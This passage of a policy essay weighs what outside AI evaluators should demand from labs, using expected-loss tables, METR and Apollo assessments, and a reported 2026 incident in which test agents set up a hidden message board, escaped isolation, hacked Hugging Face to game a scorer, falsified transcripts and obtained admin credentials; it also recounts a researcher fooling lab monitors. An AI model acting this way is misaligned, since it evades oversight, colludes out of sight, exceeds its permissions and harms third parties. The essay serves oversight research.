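| Behavioural and white-box | 80% | 1.475 | 1.5 |
| The same, if white-box methods do badly on new cases | 55% | 2.725 | 0.25 |

The last row matters because the deception probes that Goyal and colleagues trained did far worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. A similar drop here would eliminate five-sixths of the gain from white-box methods.

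The table's figures also depend on the assumption that adding white-box methods causes no extra false alarms. If they raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%, the gain would fall from 1.5 to about 1 at the 80% catch rate, and to zero at the 55% catch rate. In the 55% case, white-box methods would add alarms on 5% of misaligned models and 5% of sound ones, so an alarm that only they raised would not help the lab judge whether a model is misaligned.

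The starting probability is a guess, and the ranking depends on it. At 1% instead of 5%, white-box methods reduce the expected loss by only 0.3. At 20%, the lab should hold the model back unless it has good evidence that the model is sound. A clean behavioural test is too weak to change that decision, so the test doesn't reduce the expected loss. The combined tests, with their 80% catch rate, can change it, and they cut the expected loss from 8 to 4.4. Two people who agree about how well probes work could therefore disagree about whether to ask for activations.

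If nobody can delay the release, the expected loss stays at 5 whatever the tests find, so every test in this example is worth nothing. Outside the example, a test might still warn customers or help the lab train its next model. But the power to delay a release largely determines what the other measures are worth, so an evaluator should find out early who has it.

To decide how to spend their time, evaluators also have to divide what each piece of work saves by the weeks it takes. If the white-box work takes ten weeks and saves 1.5, it saves 0.15 a week. Checking a monitoring system for two weeks would come first if it saved 0.4, which is 0.2 a week.

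### METR's three questions

Nobody outside a lab has reliable numbers to put in the formula, so organisations set priorities in other ways. METR chose three subjects for its assessments of labs:

- Alignment: what a lab's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of something worse.
- Control: whether AI agents inside the lab could do serious harm without being caught.
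- AI R&D acceleration: how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the lab.

A year earlier, METR (2025) had divided its work into capabilities, monitoring and risk assessment. The newer subjects depend much more on what happens inside a lab, and evaluators can study them only with the lab's records. This fits METR's conclusion from its first Frontier Risk Report that, for misalignment, periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than testing one model when it goes on sale.

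In that report, METR also gave little weight to benchmarks of a model's tendencies or to staged demonstrations of misalignment, and more to real incidents. It found that the most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, which made monitoring that reasoning likely to work. The better this monitoring works, the less evaluators gain from any other way of catching the same behaviour.

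METR's work inside Anthropic shows that evaluators can find safety demands that are easy for labs to meet. A researcher spent three weeks playing a misbehaving AI agent and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Extending monitoring to an agent's reasoning would take a lab much less work than redesigning the monitors.

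Assessments vary widely in how much they require from a lab. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. METR's study of AI R&D acceleration used much more, drawing on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

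The deeper study produced an important disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Scripps News reports that redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates, and that METR's team disagreed on some points. Eleven weeks of data are less useful to the public if the evaluator can publish only the rounded conclusion.

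METR's three subjects all concern loss of control, which reflects its mission. An organisation worried about terrorists using AI to make a pathogen would choose others. METR's list also doesn't specify which tools evaluators should ask for, or which should come first. For example, an evaluator could investigate whether training is hiding misalignment by examining activations, training records or both.

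Skilled people and labs' cooperation are probably harder for METR to get than money, since its *Updates* page reports commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. That is a reason to measure what each safety demand requires in weeks rather than dollars.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in her own name, also questions the order of current demands. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about loss of control that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and the science has no settled methods for measuring the risk. On this view, labs should publish their evidence before anyone tries to certify it. The argument is persuasive for broad verdicts such as "this model is safe", but weaker for narrow claims, since an auditor can already check whether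 a lab ran the test it described.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades companies on safety twice a year. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June and graded the domains they knew about. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, which the institute lists as both a C and a C+.

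The index ranks companies, but anyone who uses it to decide what to demand from them also accepts its weights. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain and let each expert decide what mattered most. It then averaged the six domains with equal weight, although they contain between four and ten indicators each. If an expert treats the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four under "existential safety" counts for 1/24 of the overall grade, and each of the ten under "information sharing" counts for 1/60.

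Access for external testers before release is one of six indicators under "risk assessment", so on the same assumption it counts for 1/36 of the overall score. If a lab opened its models' activations to every qualified evaluator and this raised its grade on that indicator by a whole letter, its overall score would rise by about 0.03. Interpretability appears only as an example of the safety research that companies might publish, so a lab that wanted a better grade would have little reason to start with interpretability research or access for evaluators.

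The choice of domains affects some companies' ranks more than others'. Anthropic has the best or joint best letter grade in every domain, so it would stay near the top under almost any weights. xAI came seventh, partly because it failed on "current harms". Without that domain, the published letter grades would put it fifth.

The experts' recommendations are more useful for ranking demands than the grades. They want OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override its safety advisory group, and to study the risks of using a model internally before using it widely. They want Google DeepMind to make clear who can stop a release. Their main recommendations don't include opening models' internals. One expert argued that interpretability is inadequate as a primary safety strategy because "detection is not prevention", which is correct but applies equally to behavioural tests. Detection can lead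 to prevention if someone has the power to act on what is found, and the recommendation to Google DeepMind is about who has that power.

The index doesn't consider cost, so a company can't use it to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on watermarks or on outside testing. It also can't grade what companies keep secret. The institute's example is spending on cybersecurity to protect model weights, which companies rarely disclose. A ranking based on public evidence will tend to favour demands that outsiders can easily see a company has met.

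### Surveys of experts

*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 experts from labs, universities and civil society on how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading labs should do. On average, the experts agreed with all 50. Agreement reached 98% for several practices, including third-party audits of models.

The survey was useful evidence that such practices were not fringe ideas. But a list of 50 good demands is little help to someone who has time for only three, and respondents could agree with one statement without giving up another. The statement about audits also didn't specify how much access auditors should have.

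A later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), came closer to asking for a ranking. It asked 76 experts about 27 measures and also had them choose a preferred combination. The three measures that stood out were reporting incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before release, and risk assessments before release. Choosing a combination makes people consider whether one measure can substitute for another, because including two that do the same job takes a place that a different measure could fill.

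Both surveys are now a poor guide to how much each measure would add. They predate the embedded evaluators of 2026, the Commission's power to demand weights, and the state laws on incident reporting. An expert who ranked incident reporting first in 2024 might rank it lower today because some labs already have to do it. A better survey would describe what labs already provide and ask each expert to divide 100 weeks of evaluators' time among the remaining measures.

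### The "Most Wanted" list

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) spent more than three decades on a similar problem. It investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, but cannot make anyone comply. At any given time, it has more than 1,100 recommendations that nobody has carried out. In 1990 it began publishing a short "Most Wanted" list of the improvements it would campaign for.

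Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, to examine how the board chose its list for 2019–2020. According to GAO's *National Transportation Safety Board* (2020), the board's offices first proposed issues, and senior staff then scored 15 of them from 1 to 5 on four criteria. They multiplied the score for potential risk by 4 and the scores for likelihood of success and outside support by 2, and left the score for the number of open recommendations unchanged. An issue needed 30 of a possible 45 points to go forward.

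Crash-resistant fuel systems for helicopters, for instance, scored 2 for risk, 2 for likelihood of success, 3 for support and 4 for recommendations. The total was 8 + 4 + 6 + 4 = 22, so the issue failed.

Under these weights, a low-risk issue can pass while one with the highest possible risk fails. An issue with the highest score for risk and the lowest on everything else gets 25 points and fails. One that scores only 2 for risk, but 5 for success, 5 for support and 3 for recommendations, gets 31 and passes. The weights may suit a campaign that wants results within two years, but they would be a bad way to find the greatest danger.

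Nine issues passed the scoring, but staff and board members then changed the list. Staff dropped three issues, including distracted driving and similar lapses, which had been on the list for years and which they felt the board had campaigned on enough. They added one that had scored too low, because it seemed to have been marked more harshly than the rest for being discussed first. The five board members then proposed further changes, and three of them wanted ten issues, partly because of how a shorter list would look to the public. Distractions went back on the list. Helicopter fuel systems also went back on, as part of a broader issue, after a board member pointed to a recent high-profile crash.

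Some of these changes were sensible, but outsiders could not tell which, because the board did not fully record its reasons or explain why each issue was "ripe for action". GAO could reconstruct the reasoning only by interviewing the people involved. GAO reports that after the audit, the board published its rationale and required staff to give its members written justifications and the scoring sheets.

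The board left cost-benefit analysis, the hardest part of the decision, to the recipients of its recommendations, on the grounds that they were best placed to judge a recommendation's value. When the board recommended breathalysers for operators on all trains, the Federal Railroad Administration estimated the cost at about $80 million, plus $20 million a year, and decided not to pursue a rule.

Officials also wanted every form of transport on the list, so they did not rank issues by deaths. Road accidents caused about 95% of US transport deaths in 2018, and officials said that a list based on loss of life would have contained only road issues. NTSB's *Making the Most Wanted List* describes the later method, in which each office ranked its own items without comparing them with those of other offices. The criteria also included whether the board's "unique voice" would help, which is close to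 asking whether the change would happen anyway. Evaluators who want one item each on biology, cyberattacks and loss of control would be making a similar choice to cover every category, and they should say so.

The board tracked each recommendation until closing it, and by 2018 it had closed 82% of the roughly 15,000 it had issued. But closed recommendations had not always been carried out. For example, the agency that regulates lorries banned drivers from using hand-held phones but not hands-free ones, and the board closed its recommendation as "unacceptable action". Progress on a whole issue is harder still to judge. NTSB's *Most Wanted List* page explains that the board at one stage took specific recommendations off the list and kept only broad issues. Evaluators can tell whether a lab has given them its raw chains of thought, but nobody can say when a goal such as "Eliminate Distractions"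 has been met.

By January 2020, about a year after publication, the board had closed 35 of the 268 recommendations linked to the 2019–2020 list. GAO interviewed ten organisations that had received recommendations, and none said that the list had influenced what it did. They were already dealing with the board about each recommendation. Campaign groups found the list more useful, and one had cited it to a state legislature to support a law on devices that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars. The interviews were too few to generalise from, but they suggest that a public list is more useful to groups that already support the recommendations than it is in influencing the organisations that receive them.

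The board retired the list at the end of 2023. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the board could campaign "more nimbly" without a formal list (NTSB, 2023). The board credits the list with contributing to several reforms, including positive train control, which automatically stops a train before certain kinds of accident. The board first recommended it in 1970, before the technology was ready. NTSB's *Most Wanted List Archive* shows it on every list from 1990 to 2007, at first under the name "positive train separation", again from 2013, and for the last time in 2019–2020. Every railway required to install it has now done so. Nobody can say how much of this the list caused, but for most of the years it was listed, positive train control would have deserved a low score for likelihood of success within two years.

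## Ranking access to internals against rival demands

The NTSB bases its recommendations on accidents it has investigated. AI evaluators have had few accidents to learn from, but one of the best documented happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. That incident is a good case for comparing access to internals with seven rival demands: the raw chain of thought, checkpoints saved during training, information about how a lab uses its models internally, incident reporting, protection of the weights, evaluators' right to publish, and the power to delay a release or stop a run.

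### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's tests of how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The models had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, without internet access. They found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

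METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as set. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They wrongly thought it would check how they had obtained their answers, so agents that already had the right answer kept hacking.

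OpenAI had several chances to notice. The first message on the message board dates from 12 May, during a training run. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, OpenAI reports, a security tool raised an alert, which responding staff traced to agents using the board during a test. They advised that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, the security team removed the agents' access and rebuilt the affected service, but the leaders in charge didn't understand the board's significance, and testing resumed on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

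### Could a test of the finished model have caught it?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the final version of a model is inadequate. Some of the worst risks arise while a lab is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the lab's monitors cover every use. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested.

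The first two reasons fit the breach closely. Nobody would have given the main model a pre-release test, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. No test of a model could have shown how staff would respond to the alert of 27 June. Even a test of the finished product would probably have missed the behaviour. OpenAI later found that attacks on infrastructure could be more than 100 times rarer when it ran the models with ChatGPT's production software and instructions.

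Still, Apollo's claim is slightly too strong. METR's remote test of GPT-5.6 Sol, published two weeks before the attack, had already found that the model cheated unusually often. The test couldn't have predicted the breach, but it revealed the tendency behind the breach in one of the two models. OpenAI could have taken that as a reason to watch the next cybersecurity test more closely.

### Which demand would have given earlier warning?

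| Demand | Earliest date it could have helped | What would have had to be different |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and training records | Mid-May | Someone examines the training run while it is under way |
| Incident reporting | Late May | The team that saw the forbidden internet access reports it to people who can act |
| Power to stop a run | 27 June | Staff stop the test until they understand the alert |
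| Information on internal use | Before 7 July | An outsider asks which tests the monitors cover |
| Raw chain of thought | At least a day before the break-in; possibly May | OpenAI turns on monitors it already has |
| Activations | Unknown | OpenAI has a suitable probe and turns it on |
| Protection of weights; right to publish | No earlier warning | – |

The estimate of at least a day is OpenAI's own, for the monitoring system it was using by late August. OpenAI had improved its monitoring techniques with hindsight from the incident, so the July version might have done worse. OpenAI had run no such monitors on these tests.

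Reading the agents' activations would probably have done little to help detect the attack, because the agents wrote down what they were doing. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others read the board, called it unethical and left. A probe might have flagged the same agents, perhaps with less compute than a second model would need to read all their reasoning. But it too would have missed the attack if nobody had turned it on.

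Activations might have helped investigators explain the event afterward. They could have checked whether agents that talked themselves into continuing still represented the attack as forbidden. They could also have suppressed the agents' beliefs about the scorer to see whether the attacks stopped. But Goyal and colleagues point out that the outside investigators could not even query the main model. With query access, which is much more basic than access to activations, they could have given the model a solvable task and seen whether it still cheated.

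### Reasoning and training records

Apart from the breach, the best evidence for asking for raw chains of thought comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report, which found that the most advanced models need to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. A model planning an elaborate deception would therefore probably leave traces in its written reasoning. Deliberately giving a wrong answer takes much less reasoning, so it may leave no trace there.

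Labs can export chains of thought easily, but evaluators need a lot of time or computing power to read them. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts from the breach and used roughly $400,000 in free API credits, mostly to have AI agents read what the investigators could not. Labs also worry about their secrets. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. Evaluators doing white-box work can use this text to find which moments in a transcript to examine. Activations could partly replace it if models stopped writing their reasoning in readable form. O'Brien argues in *Evaluation Awareness* that policymakers should make sure models' reasoning remains readable.

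Transcripts can also contain false information. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that the falsification attempts it saw did not affect the logs its graders and monitors use, and that the models wrote openly about making them. A log that the agents cannot alter is the better protection against this, and it requires no access to internals.

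Evaluators can use checkpoints to find when a behaviour began, and the records of the training run to find what rewarded it. When OpenAI reviewed one of the main model's training runs, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems they should not have touched, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had also increased. In some cases training had rewarded the probing. An evaluator with only the finished model might find the habit but would have to guess its origin. The outside investigators couldn't study this either, because OpenAI limited them to events from 26 June onwards.

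Saving checkpoints takes storage, but explaining them takes the time of the people running the training. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could learn, but argues that detecting hidden aims takes different skills, which one outside group could develop and use at several labs. That works only if several labs give the group access. White-box work can't replace checkpoints, but it benefits a lot from them, because evaluators need at least two to compare a model's features at different stages of training.

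### What goes on inside the lab

Evaluators can learn from information about internal use which models a lab is running, what permissions those models have, and who or what monitors them. A three-week review of OpenAI's monitoring by two researchers from METR and Redwood Research shows what such information can reveal. CNA reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

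The burden falls mainly on the lab, which has to show outsiders its code and assign staff to escort them. Access to a model's internals cannot replace what outsiders learn this way. A probe may show that an agent is planning something forbidden, but not whether the lab monitors that agent. Brundage and colleagues would therefore have auditors examine the whole company, including its security and decision-making, and carry out extra reviews after serious incidents.

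Incident reporting lets labs learn from each other. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed its own past cybersecurity tests. According to Mowshowitz's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, a misunderstanding had left the test environment open to the internet 141,006 times, and in three cases a model had hacked into a real company. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed. An outside evaluator could have studied those models' activations for months without learning that the test environment was open.

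Reporting takes little of evaluators' time, but it exposes labs to legal trouble. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena. A lab that expects a subpoena may prefer to keep a smaller incident quiet. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because the law covers only a narrow class of harms, and only when they result from behaviour outside an evaluation. It makes sense to exempt bad behaviour that a test is designed to provoke, but the exemption should end once a model affects anyone else's systems.

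The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants more than notice of such incidents. METR proposes that labs log them systematically and that independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation. It wants to know which "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training produced them. White-box work could contribute most to incident reporting here, because the investigation starts with a known failure and looks for the cause.

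### Security, publication and the power to stop

Protecting a model's weights prevents harm directly but reveals almost nothing about the model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a malicious employee might use a lab's AI to pass its weights to a foreign government. The threat also came from the models in July, when OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. Axios reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. OpenAI later locked down the weights of the main model and related models.

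Good security takes a lab a lot of engineering work and slows its research. It requires little of evaluators unless they have to check it, which takes specialists that most evaluation teams lack. White-box access depends on good security in practice, because a lab with weak security has a good excuse for keeping outsiders away from its models. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) notes that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on security grounds. Better security would make withholding it harder to justify.

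METR's report on the breach describes a pressure on publication that contracts don't cover. Its investigators did not want to discourage labs from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they acknowledge that this influenced decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Guaranteeing evaluators the right to return would reduce this pressure, which a guaranteed right to publish would not remove. White-box findings need more protection than most, because a lab can plausibly call almost any detail of its model's internals a trade secret.

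The alert of 27 June shows why someone needs the power to stop a run. The staff on call had correctly traced the activity to agents using a message board, and they let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But a false alarm can then halt expensive work, which will give staff a reason to resent monitors that raise too many false alarms.

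These rules give the power to the lab's own staff, and outsiders have no equivalent. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Infobae reports that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. Other evaluators may learn more about the value of their work from that study than from another month with any model.

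### Dividing 24 person-months

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six evaluators working at OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months. The pilot covers four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can bring this out, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. An equal split would give each question six person-months.

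Suppose instead that a team of this size could choose any work it liked. After setting aside two person-months for agreeing terms and writing up, it would have 22 left. The table scores each kind of work by the harm it would prevent beyond what ordinary behavioural tests prevent, with the score per person-month in brackets. The scores are invented for illustration, and the evidence above supports at most their rough order.

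| Work | Person-months | A model hiding its aims | Help with weapons or cyberattacks | A lab losing track of its agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | 5 | 10 (2.00) | 3 (0.60) | 12 (2.40) |
| Checkpoints and training records | 6 | 9 (1.50) | 3 (0.50) | 6 (1.00) |
| Internal use and monitoring | 6 | 6 (1.00) | 4 (0.67) | 18 (3.00) |
| Investigating incidents | 3 | 4 (1.33) | 3 (1.00) | 6 (2.00) |
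| Checking protection of weights | 4 | 1 (0.25) | 10 (2.50) | 5 (1.25) |
| Activations and steering | 8 | 10 (1.25) | 2 (0.25) | 2 (0.25) |

A team worried about hidden aims would start with chains of thought (5 person-months), then checkpoints (6), then incidents (3). Those take 14 person-months in total, and the remaining eight are just enough for white-box work on activations. That work ranks fourth of six but gets the largest share of the team's time because it is slow.

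If the worry is weapons or cyberattacks, checking the protection of the weights comes first, because a thief can run a stolen model without its safeguards. Incidents come second. After those seven person-months, the team should probably turn to work the table doesn't list and test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, because evaluators can learn most about its dangerous abilities that way. If such tests are worth 0.8 per person-month, they beat everything else in the column and should get the other 15 person-months. Activations come last because a model usually displays these abilities when asked. They would matter more if the model were underperforming on purpose, but that is already part of the first concern.

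For a lab losing track of its agents, the order is internal use, chains of thought, incidents and weights, which together take 18 person-months. The team can spend the remaining four person-months on two-thirds of the work on checkpoints. If partly finished work earns a proportional share of its value, the plan scores 18 + 12 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 45. The plan leaves no time for activations, which would need a score above 24 to come first, twelve times their score in the table.

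A plausible change of assumption could put activations at the top only under the first concern. One such assumption is that the work takes eight person-months. Much of that time would go on building probes and steering directions, which the lab may already have. If the lab shared them and the work took four person-months, the score would be 10 ÷ 4 = 2.50 per person-month, ahead of chains of thought. Access parity, or a clause that gave Apollo the results of Goodfire's work at OpenAI, would therefore do more for white-box work than simply opening the activations to evaluators, at least for a small team.

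The other assumption is that models keep writing down most of what matters. If they stopped, the score for chains of thought might fall from 10 to 4, or 0.80 per person-month. Activations would then catch things that no other method could, and their score might double to 20, or 2.50 per person-month, provided that probes work. If probes did as badly on unfamiliar lies as in the earlier example and lost five-sixths of their value, the score for activations would fall from 20 to 3.3, or 0.42 per person-month, and they would drop to fifth. People who disagree about where to rank activations may be disagreeing about whether models will keep writing down what matters or whether probes will work, and evaluators can test both predictions.

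The table leaves out the right to publish and the power to delay because they change the value of all the other work. For example, the plan for a lab losing track of its agents scores 45 if the lab acts on every finding, but 18 if it acts on 40% of them. A firm right to publish might raise that share to 50%, adding 4.5 to the score, and an outside power to delay might raise it to 60%, adding 9. But evaluators might have a 50% chance of getting better publication terms by asking and a 10% chance of getting the power to delay, so the expected gains from asking are 2.25 and 0.9. Evaluators should press the lab for the right to publish and leave the power to delay to legislators, who can require it by law.

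### Who puts what first

The case for ranking access to internals first rests on evaluation awareness, which Apollo Research (2026) made its main argument for deeper access in May. Apollo has wanted evaluators to look inside models since at least 2024, when it helped with a paper by Casper and colleagues and called interpretability-based evaluation a core part of its vision.

By the autumn, though, Apollo had shifted its emphasis to training and internal use. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a lab must be able to make to continue safely, which correspond to the four questions of the OpenAI pilot. An evaluator could do useful work on all four claims without reading the model's activations. Apollo still makes its earlier argument, listing evaluation awareness among its three objections to testing only the final model. But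 it says many of the risks it cares about begin before the tests that evaluation awareness makes unreliable.

METR starts from the lab's own incidents and agents. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* asks what the public needs to know about AI development inside labs, and has no heading on access to activations. The difference between METR and Apollo is smaller than it looks. METR's approach works as long as models reason in readable text and labs keep honest records. METR is also collecting the evidence that would show if that reasoning was becoming unreadable, which would be the time to rank access to activations higher.

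Others think labs already have more warnings than they act on. In its technical report, OpenAI plans to harden its research systems first and then turn to monitoring. A lab has some self-interest in this order, since it can improve its own security without giving outsiders access, but METR also put security first in its 2025 advice to the US government. Mowshowitz thinks the most serious failure was not training the models properly. He also criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for leaving models unsupervised with their safeguards lowered, without first having them try to break out.

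The breach supports this group on one important point. Between late May and early July, OpenAI had no rule for acting on the information it had, and giving outsiders more access would not have supplied one. But the staff on call also misjudged how serious the message board was, and someone who had studied the model's training runs might have judged better. Limits on what a lab may do work best when the people enforcing them can interpret the evidence they see.

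### Law, negotiation and money

Some of these demands belong in law now because a lab has the most reason to refuse them when they matter most. Incident reporting is the clearest case, and the duty should cover incidents that begin in a test and spread beyond it. A law can also require each lab to name someone with the authority to stop a run, and to record why whenever that person decides not to. This would have sent the decision on 27 June to someone senior, though it would not have guaranteed a better one. A minimum version of evaluators' right to publish is just as easy to write into law. A lab could remove secrets, but it could not remove a conclusion or forbid evaluators to disclose that they had to leave something out.

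A right to request activations can go into the same statute, because it requires little of labs until a qualified evaluator uses it. It is less urgent than the other three demands, since none of the warnings missed in July depended on it.

Evaluators should negotiate over what differs from lab to lab, such as which checkpoints they can sample, how much raw reasoning they can export and which monitoring records they see. They should also ask for any probes and steering tools the lab has already built, since these save them the most time. If a lab refuses access to internals, evaluators can ask for more data or computing power instead, as Goyal and colleagues suggest, but these are a poor substitute when they suspect the model is hiding something.

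Money is the main obstacle for the rest. Governments can help pay to protect weights against foreign states, since few companies could do this alone. Funders can pay for evaluators' own security, for the computing power to read thousands of transcripts, and for a few teams that study training runs at several labs. Funders should also pay for research on whether probes work on lies they were not trained to detect. The rank of white-box access depends on the answer, and evaluators with a four-month contract won't have time to find out.
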